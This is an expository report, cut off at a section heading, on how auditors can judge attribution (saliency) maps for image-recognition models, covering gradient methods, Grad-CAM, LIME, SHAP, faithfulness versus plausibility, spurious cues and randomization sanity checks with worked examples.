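# Misleading explanations in audits of image-recognition AI: medicine, driving and content moderation

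## What an attribution map is and what an auditor asks of it

An attribution map, often called a saliency map, is a heat map that scores each pixel or region of an image by its supposed importance to a model's output. Vendors and developers of image-recognition systems often present these maps as evidence that a system decides for good reasons. In this report, an auditor is anyone who has to weigh that evidence, whether a developer's tester, a hospital reviewer, an assessment body, a regulator or an outside researcher.

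Suppose a hospital reviewer must decide whether to approve a pneumonia detector for the radiology department. The vendor sends a chest X-ray, the model's output (pneumonia, 0.93) and a map with a red patch over the lower right lung, where a radiologist would also look. The reviewer would like to conclude that the model found disease in the lung. Whether the map supports that conclusion depends on what the software computed to draw it.

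### From pixels to a class score

An image enters the model as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function, and repeats the procedure layer after layer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole calculation as

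$$f(x) = W^m\,\phi(W^{m-1}\,\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x + b^1)\dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\phi$ is usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a convolutional network, a standard design for images, many layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly one pattern appears at each place.

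The last layer produces one number per class, the class score $S_c(x)$, and the model picks the class with the highest score. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c}/\sum_k e^{S_k}$, and the 0.93 on the reviewer's screen is one of these. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score because a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. A map computed from the probability of pneumonia may therefore partly reflect evidence against the other diagnoses.

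This arithmetic doesn't give a reason for the prediction. An attribution method is a separate calculation that takes the model and the image and returns an importance score for each pixel or region. Wang and colleagues point out that the problem has no unique solution, because a single prediction must be divided among $d$ unknown scores and "importance" has no agreed mathematical definition. Each method uses its own definition.

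### Maps from gradients

In a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, the weight on a pixel is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score. The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues displays their size:

$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

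A gradient attribution map measures how much the model's score would change if pixel $i$ changed very slightly. One version for colour images keeps the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

Sensitivity to a small change, however, differs from contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, a lung shadow could stay dark on a gradient map if it is already so dense that making it slightly denser doesn't change the output.

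Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input treats a contribution as an amount times a weight, which is exactly right for a linear model without an offset. In the flat example it still gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes other side effects. If the software stores black as 0, a black pixel always scores 0, so the map leaves out a black ball on a white background even when the classifier correctly recognises it. A sharp edge in the image can also produce a sharp edge in the map where the gradient has none, so some of the crispness that makes a map of an X-ray convincing may come from the X-ray itself.

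Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, starts from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, and adds up the gradients along a straight line of intermediate images leading to the real one:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The method credits each pixel for its effect on the score along the whole path from the blank baseline $x'$ to the actual image $x$, including the part before the score went flat. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full change in output. The attributions always sum to the total change in score, $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$.

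The drawback is that the attributions depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, illustrates this with the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, each variable receives ½. With the baseline $(1,0)$, the first receives 0 and the second receives 1. The model and prediction are the same, and both attributions are correct, because each explains the change from a different baseline. An auditor therefore needs to know the baseline to tell which change a map explains.

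Raw gradient maps look speckled. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The method averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Gradients can change sharply between images that look identical to a person, so a local average should be more informative than the gradient at a single point. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the results by eye because they had no ground truth to compare with. They also acknowledge that the speckle in an unsmoothed map might correctly describe a network that depends on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would make the map easier to read but less accurate.

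Guided backpropagation alters the gradient calculation itself. A network computes its gradient by passing a signal $R$ backwards through the layers. At each ReLU with input $z$, the method of Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, lets the signal through only where the forward input and the backward signal are both positive:

$$R^{(l)} = \mathbf 1[z^{(l)} > 0]\cdot \mathbf 1[R^{(l+1)} > 0]\cdot R^{(l+1)}$$

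The method aims to keep only what raises the score. Its pictures are very sharp, but Springenberg and colleagues state that the result is an "imputed version" of the gradient, not the true gradient. The calculation therefore no longer measures how the score responds to a pixel, and a sharp outline of the lung may have little to do with the diagnosis.

### Grad-CAM, worked by hand

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, produces the soft blobs of colour that many readers will have seen. It works on the feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ of the last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. Each feature map, or channel, gets a weight equal to its average gradient over all $Z$ positions, and the map is the weighted sum with negative values removed:

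$$\alpha_k = \frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

In words: find the patterns that raise the class score, then colour the places where those patterns appear.

A grid of two cells by two, with two channels, is small enough to do on paper. Let the top-left cell cover the lung and the bottom-right cell a hospital tag in the corner of the film. Suppose the activations $A$ and their gradients $G$ are

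$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad G^1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are $\alpha_1 = (0+1+1+2)/4 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = (0-1-1+0)/4 = -0.5$. The weighted sum, before and after the ReLU, is

$$1\cdot A^1 - 0.5\cdot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}4&-0.5\\-0.5&2\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; L = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

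Stretched over the X-ray, this map shows the lung glowing twice as brightly as the tag.

Now suppose that the rest of the network is a plain weighted sum, with the gradients as its weights and no offset. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient and adding the two channels gives each cell's real contribution:

$$G^1\odot A^1 + G^2\odot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 2. The lung contributed nothing to it, and everything that raised it came from the tag. Grad-CAM's error came from the averaging step, which applied channel 1's sensitivity at the other three positions to the lung. Sarpong and Commey list this as a known fault and name a later variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging and would colour only the tag here. The fault does not affect networks that average each feature map over the whole image just before a final linear layer, because the gradient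 there is the same at every position and averaging it loses nothing. The auditor therefore needs to know the network's architecture as well as the name of the method.

The ReLU discards evidence against the class, so a region that lowered the pneumonia score looks the same as one that had no effect. The map is also coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues used a 14 by 14 grid on two common networks, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels across in an image 224 pixels wide. The smooth contours on the screen come from interpolation between those cells.

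### Maps from hiding parts of the image

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. An outside auditor who can only submit images and read off scores can cover part of the picture and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this to find out which parts of a scene mattered to a classifier. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with patch $p$ covered, the patch's importance is the drop in score:

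$$a_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus p})$$

Covering one patch at a time can miss a cue that appears twice, since either copy may be enough on its own. LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides many combinations instead. It cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets, records the model's output $f(z)$ for each altered image $z$, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results:

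$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z'$ lists which patches are visible, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to versions close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises explanations that use too many patches. The fitted weights are the map, a simple approximation of the model that is valid near this image.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. With $v(T)$ for the score when only the regions in set $T$ are visible, region $i$ out of $d$ receives

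$$a_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

This is the average change in score when region $i$ appears, taken over every order in which the regions could be uncovered. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature scores, only one has a certain set of desirable properties. The proof does not specify what replaces a hidden region, so someone still has to choose grey, black, blur or a patch from another X-ray, and the numbers change with the choice. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations, so in practice software estimates the value by sampling.

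In all three methods, the score may drop simply because the network has never seen anything like the altered picture, a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues raised against tests that alter pixels. If a grey rectangle covers the lung in a chest X-ray, a fall in the pneumonia score could mean that the lung mattered or that the rectangle made the image unfamiliar to the model.

Attribution methods often disagree because they use different definitions of attribution. For $f = \min(x_1,x_2)$ at the point $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while the game-theory rule gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, call it somewhat subjective to prefer either. The disagreement is large in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which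 the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A vendor can therefore try several methods and send the auditor the map that looks best.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used. It is plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In the Grad-CAM example, the highlighted lung was plausible but unfaithful.

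Real networks produce the same split. For *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits after shuffling the labels, so that a "0" might carry the label 7. The networks memorised the training set with over 95 per cent accuracy but did no better than chance on new images, so they had learned nothing general about what a zero looks like. Yet guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a zero as positive evidence, much as one would hope to see from a working model. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst judging by eye could mistake the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input for legitimate ones. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces rather similar pictures.

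An accurate map can also look wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier, described by Ribeiro and colleagues, that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map that highlighted the snow and not the animal would look broken, but it would correctly show what the model relied on. An auditor who rejects odd-looking maps as technical failures could discard some of the most useful ones.

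For the same reason, comparing maps with a radiologist's outline of the diseased area proves little. Sarpong and Commey note that such overlap scores mix plausibility with faithfulness, because a method can match the human outline perfectly while the model relies on something outside it. When a map looks wrong, the fault may lie in the model or in the method that drew the map, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably separate the two.

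### Spurious cues, and why location is not enough

The reviewer mainly worries that the network relies on a spurious cue, an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the thing being judged. The standard example is a hospital tag on an X-ray. If most of the pneumonia X-rays came from one hospital, its tag predicts pneumonia, and training a network only to get the labels right does not stop it from using the tag.

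Ordinary accuracy testing tends to miss such cues, because the test images usually come from the same collection and contain the same coincidence. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", a word from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to "Atheism". The explanation revealed the problem because each feature was a word, and anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

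Regions of an image are harder to interpret, because an attribution map shows which areas mattered to the model but not what about them mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of highlighted patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Grad-CAM, which easily locates a cat in a picture but produces a map so coarse that it is unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" over some other cat. They combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation to bring out the stripes and pointed ears. This adds detail, but guided backpropagation is the method that kept tracing digits for a network trained on shuffled labels.

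A red patch on the lung in the X-ray could mean that the model detects the cloudiness of pneumonia, but it could equally mean that the model responds to the exposure setting, the grain of a particular scanner, or a tube that crosses the chest at that spot. Even a perfectly faithful map would look the same in all these cases. A faithful map can be evidence that the model doesn't rely on a cue elsewhere in the image, such as a tag in the corner, but it can't rule out a cue that overlaps the lung or make one less likely.

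### Four questions

Whether the explanation is "good" is too vague for the reviewer to test, whatever a legal duty to explain may require of the vendor. The reviewer can instead test four narrower questions, and a favourable answer to one does not imply a favourable answer to the others.

1. Does the map depend on the model? If the picture stays much the same after someone replaces the trained weights or the training labels with random ones, it cannot be evidence about what this model learned. Such a check is called a randomization test, and the shuffled digits were an example. Passing it is a minimum, since a map can change with the weights and still point to the wrong place.

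2. Does it reveal a cue that nobody suspected? Confirming a known problem is easier than finding a new one. A reviewer who already suspects the tag knows where to look, while one who suspects nothing has to notice something odd in a set of maps that mostly look fine.

3. Does it help the person reading it? A faithful map may still leave a radiologist no better at catching the model's errors, or may make a wrong output more persuasive. Only an experiment with readers can settle this.

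4. Could someone have altered it? Sarpong and Commey describe changes to an image, too small to notice, that leave the prediction almost untouched and redraw the map, as well as models built to look fair under LIME and SHAP while discriminating on real data. The reviewer received the X-ray, the score and the map from the company that wants the approval, so this question applies even if the first three have good answers.

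## Testing whether the map depends on the trained model

The hospital reviewer can use two randomization tests, also called sanity checks, from Adebayo and colleagues to find out whether a map depends on the model. One test randomizes the model's weights, and the other shuffles the training labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they trained networks on shuffled digit labels.

### Replacing the weights

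The weight test needs a copy of the model and a set of images, but no retraining.

1. Compute the map of each image with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers. Leave the layers below as they are and compute the maps again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, recompute the maps, and repeat until no trained weights remain.
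4. At each stage, measure how similar the new maps are to the originals.

Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. They also randomized one layer at a time, keeping the rest as trained, to see which layers a map depends on. Their largest test used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomized the network in 17 steps.

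"Similar" needs a number. Spearman's rank correlation ignores the size of the attributions and compares only their order. If $d_i$ is the difference between region $i$'s rank in one map and its rank in the other, and no two of the $n$ regions tie, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in the two pictures, and is 1 for identical pictures. To learn what counts as a low score, Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with pure noise. Averaged over 50 images, every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

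### Retraining on shuffled labels

In the label test, the tester shuffles the training labels to break the link between images and diagnoses. The tester then trains a network of the same design until it has memorized more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, and compares its maps with those of the properly trained network on the same test images. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the maps stay the same, they do not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

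The label test takes far longer than the weight test. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls it extremely time-consuming, because a network takes a long time to fit random labels and needs its own training settings to do so. The label test also requires the training images, which a vendor may be unable or unwilling to share. A hospital reviewer could realistically run the weight test and ask the vendor to run the label test.

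### Passes, failures and an edge detector

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in the maps from these two failing methods on any network or dataset, no matter how much of the model they had randomized.

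One of their examples resembles the reviewer's problem. They trained a network to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray and drew a guided backpropagation map, then replaced all the weights with random ones and drew the map again. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, and either would have looked convincing in a vendor's file.

The maps that failed look a lot like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a one-layer network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. That pattern stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map shows edges even if the filter is random. In a chest X-ray, the ribs,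 the heart border and the margin of a dense patch of pneumonia are all edges. A map can therefore outline the pneumonia even if the model can't recognize it, and a radiologist who expects to see that outline will be inclined to accept the map.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the problem extends well beyond guided backpropagation. They tested a family of methods that send a custom relevance score backwards through the network in place of the gradient. Nearly all of them failed, including several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides each neuron's score among its inputs. Sending a score backwards amounts to multiplying it by one matrix per layer. If these matrices contain only non-negative numbers, their product drifts towards a matrix that turns every starting point into the same picture at a different brightness. Three identical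 small layers are enough to show the effect:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^3 = \begin{pmatrix}13&8\\8&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Let $(1,0)$ stand for "explain pneumonia" and $(0,1)$ for "explain healthy". The first becomes $(13,8)$ and the second $(8,5)$. In both maps, the first region is about 1.6 times as important as the second, although the maps are meant to explain opposite diagnoses. Sixt and colleagues regard negative scores as crucial to preventing this. Of the modified methods they tested, only DeepLIFT passed.

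### Why integrated gradients still looked right

Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients by randomizing the layers of Inception v3, starting from the top. The bird in the photograph was still visible in the map after several blocks had been randomized. But if the values in the map kept their plus and minus signs, its rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

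Five regions are enough to reproduce the split. Suppose a method gives these attributions before and after randomization:

$$\text{before: } (5, -4, 3, -2, 1) \qquad \text{after: } (-5, 4, 3, -2, 1)$$

Many displays drop the signs and show only the size of each attribution. Both maps then become $(5,4,3,2,1)$, the pictures are identical and the rank correlation is 1. With the signs kept, the ranks from lowest to highest are $(5,1,4,2,3)$ before and $(1,5,4,2,3)$ after. The first two regions have swapped places, so $\sum d_i^2 = 16 + 16 = 32$ and

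$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 32}{5 \times 24} = -0.6$$

The region that counted most in favour of pneumonia now counts most against it, and the unsigned picture hides the reversal.

The sizes of the scores persist because integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, and bright pixels tend to get large positive or negative scores, so the image's own structure remains visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers in place of gradients.

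The measurement was in dispute from the start. An earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), concluded that random networks produce explanations visually and numerically similar to those of trained ones. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to that version, traced the numerical similarity for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis, dropping the signs of the attributions and counting background pixels. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical handwritten-digit image is black, so the same share of attributions is zero in both maps by construction. Even when only half the pixels are zero in both maps, random positive values in the rest give a rank correlation above 0.8.

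Sundararajan and Taly recalculated the comparison on 50 digits. With unsigned values, the correlation between trained and random networks was close to 1 across all pixels and about 0.4 across only the non-black pixels. It stayed at about 0.4 because both maps are still multiplied by the same image, and a simulation with random gradients gave a similar average of 0.424. With signed values, the correlation fell to 0. An auditor who receives a single similarity figure for these two networks could therefore see a value near 1, 0.4 or 0, depending on how it was calculated.

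Sundararajan and Taly agreed that the display needs work, and they didn't conclude that the maps are trustworthy. Software usually stretches each map to fill the whole colour range, for example, which hides that a broken network's attributions add up to almost nothing. The final version of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports signed and unsigned results side by side. The usual picture doesn't show that the signed numbers depend on the model.

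### The task can decide the result

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises a deeper objection, that the maps for a trained network and a random one can agree because both are correct. In a picture of a handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only object, so a correct map for a trained network highlights it. A random network of the same design also responds to strokes and not to the empty background, so a correct map for that network may highlight the digit too. The agreement is then not evidence that the method is faulty. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

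They state the point in the language of causal inference. The tester wants to know how the choice of model (trained or random) affects the map. But the task, meaning the images together with the question about them, shapes both the trained model and the images on which the tester draws the maps. The task is therefore a confounder, and the remedy is to compare models within each task and average over many tasks:

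$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $E(x; M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random model. The original test covers only natural tasks, where the trained and random maps are most likely to coincide.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks on which the two maps ought to differ, and compared plain gradients with guided backpropagation:

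- They deleted the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, the guided backpropagation map of this network clearly differed from that of a random one.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99 per cent accuracy. Both methods highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.
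- They put two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the object from the first of two groups. After training to about 77 per cent accuracy, the network's maps marked only the espresso. A random network, and one that had not trained on the pairs, produced maps that marked both pictures.

Guided backpropagation passed every time. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that nobody should debug a model with a map that doesn't depend on it. They object that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish one popular method from another.

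Their evidence covers only two methods and the weight test, and they judged the maps by eye, though on tasks where they knew the right answer. It shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but not that it does so on a given medical task. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, interprets a failure just as narrowly, as showing that, for this combination of method and task, the network's built-in structure is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation.

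The restricted reading is enough for the hospital reviewer. Chest X-rays resemble the digits in that nearly every film has the same anatomy in the middle. If a random detector and the trained one produce the same map, the reviewer can't use it to tell them apart, whether the method or the task is at fault.

### Disputes over layer-by-layer randomization

Other critics accepted the tasks but questioned the procedure. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) started from conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly in the weight test, but they clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the model's output fell.

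One cause is that the similarity measures reward noise. For a window $A$ of one map and the matching window $B$ of the other, SSIM is a product of two factors:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \ell(A,B)\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

Here $\ell$ compares the average values of the two windows, cov is their covariance, var is the variance of each and $c$ is a small constant. If one map is random noise, the covariance is zero on average and the second factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the model and generated new random noise each time would therefore score very well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, so this test scores gradient maps too favorably.

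The other cause is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the model working. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can make the grass matter, and a faithful map should keep it blank. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. According to a formula from Binder and colleagues, a group of activations has at most about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing an equally large group ten times as strong at a neuron with random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map would not be expected to change much.

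They concluded that the test can support a yes-or-no answer on whether randomization affects a map, but can't rank the methods that pass. They also conceded that their blurring test is imperfect, because a partly blurred image is unnatural.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their first version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. Their second compares only the trained network with a completely random one and drops the similarity score. It measures how disordered the map's values are, as an entropy $\xi$, and reports the relative increase:

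$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{random model}) - \xi(\text{trained model})}{\xi(\text{trained model})}$$

With this second version, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. The revision does not fully fix the test, because in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one form of LRP ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also found that the maps from every method they tested changed at least a little, so all the methods pass a yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change at all for guided backpropagation. A "pass" may therefore mean only that the tester set a low threshold.

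### Transformer maps that barely moved

A case from September 2026 shows the limit of the defence that a partly randomized model is still partly the same model. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, Valerio and Ticona (2026) tested six pretrained image networks on photographs of healthy and diseased cattle. Three were convolutional, and three were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. Valerio and Ticona left the networks unchanged and trained only a final linear layer on top of each.

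They randomized the last block of each network and compared maps on 12 images. For their main methods, Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks and a related gradient–activation product on the transformers, the correlation with the original map fell to between −0.07 and 0.11. LeGrad, a second method that they ran on the transformers, behaved differently:

| Transformer | Correlation of LeGrad maps, last block random | Predictions changed | Correlation, all blocks random |
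|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 0.958 | 8 of 12 | 0.003 |
| CLIP | 0.938 | 4 of 12 | −0.060 |
| MAE | 0.957 | 6 of 12 | 0.122 |

When one block was randomized, the model changed its diagnosis for a third to two thirds of the animals, but the maps hardly changed. The lower layers that were not randomized can explain why a map keeps some of its structure, but the map still doesn't explain the new diagnosis. Valerio and Ticona call the failure bounded because the maps did change once every block was random, and they published the other method's maps instead. Twelve images is a small sample, but a test that compared only the trained network with a fully random one would have missed the problem.

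*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection, found a similar pattern in SmoothGrad on a convolutional network. After the classifier and the last feature block were randomized, SmoothGrad maps of 40 apple images still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the original maps, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier blocks were also randomized. SmoothGrad also pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM, but *FedXCrop* advises caution about that score because much of the SmoothGrad map reflects low-level image structure.

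### How to run and report the test

The reviewer should run the test on the vendor's own model, with the vendor's own explanation software and images from the intended use, because results don't transfer well between settings. Plain gradients had passed the test on photographs, but in *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart traces, their maps lost similarity to the original maps more slowly than those of most other methods, and the similarity never quite reached zero. Researchers have also adapted the test to other kinds of output, as in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023).

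The number of images tested belongs in the report. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* describes a weight test of Grad-CAM on chest X-rays, which is the reviewer's situation, but the test used only two normal and two pneumonia films per model. Four films can expose a method whose maps never react to changes in the weights, but they can't show how often a map fails to react. All the films were correctly classified, so the test also can't show whether the maps react on films that the model gets wrong.

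Similarity scores need reference points, and Valerio and Ticona provide two good ones. They trained 25 final layers for each network, and their ceiling is the agreement between maps from two halves of that set, which ranged from 0.950 to 0.983. Their floor is the agreement between maps of two different images of the same class. Such a floor matters in radiology, where two chest maps may correlate simply because the lungs are in the same place in both images. Without it, a residual correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 is hard to interpret.

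One measure is not enough, because measures can contradict each other. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the rank correlation of a map's patches turned negative after full randomization, and the overlap between the top tenth of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with only positive values. For example, the maps $(9,10,11)$ and $(11,10,9)$ rank their regions in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.99. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), by contrast, only SSIM showed a change in the maps of one LRP variant after the last three layers were randomized. A report should give at least a signed rank correlation (where the method produces signs), the overlap of the top regions and the maps themselves on a fixed colour scale.

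The model's performance should appear alongside the similarity scores. *Signal or noise?* plots both at each stage, so a reader can see whether the maps deteriorate as fast as the classifier. A stable map is much more worrying if the predictions have collapsed than if they haven't. Running the cascade from the bottom layer upwards as well, as Hedström and colleagues do, addresses the objection that intact lower layers keep the map stable.

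Random networks can also serve as a comparison group in a hypothesis test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish because of careless statistics, proposes a test along these lines. Suppose the vendor reports that 70 per cent of the map's heat falls inside the lungs. The reviewer randomizes the network 19 times and measures the same share each time. If training made no difference, the trained model would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 random networks. If the random networks also put about 70 per cent inside the lungs, the vendor's figure reflects where lungs are on a film.

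### What a pass leaves unproved

Passing the weight test shows that the map depends on the model's weights. Sarpong and Commey call both tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for the task. In *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, Hsu and Yu (2026) likewise treat the weight test as a minimum requirement for their own brain-tumour maps, and say that passing it isn't evidence that a map identifies clinically meaningful structures.

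The four-cell Grad-CAM map, which highlighted the lung more than the hospital tag, would probably have passed the test too, since new random weights would almost certainly have changed it. Similar maps can also come from different calculations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) traces the paths that an attribution takes through a network and finds that, for individual images, the similarity between two maps is almost unrelated to the similarity between their underlying paths.

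Passing the weight test also does not show that a model relies on signs of the disease. Valerio and Ticona shrank each cattle photograph to a grid of 4 by 4 coloured blocks, too coarse to show a blister or skin lump, and trained a simple classifier on the result. It still recognized 65 per cent of the foot-and-mouth cases, apparently from how the pictures were framed, since many were close-ups of a mouth held open by gloved hands. It is unclear whether the six networks used the same cue. Their main maps had passed the weight test, but no veterinary specialist had checked whether any of the maps highlighted a lesion.

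## Looking for a spurious cue that nobody has named

The gloved hands in the cattle photographs were a cue that an observer could see and name, but the hospital reviewer may have no such obvious cue to check. The pneumonia detector's maps change when its weights change, but the reviewer also needs to know whether they would reveal a cue that nobody has thought of. Maps have revealed such cues before, and the best-known case involves photographs of horses.

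### A copyright tag on the horse photographs

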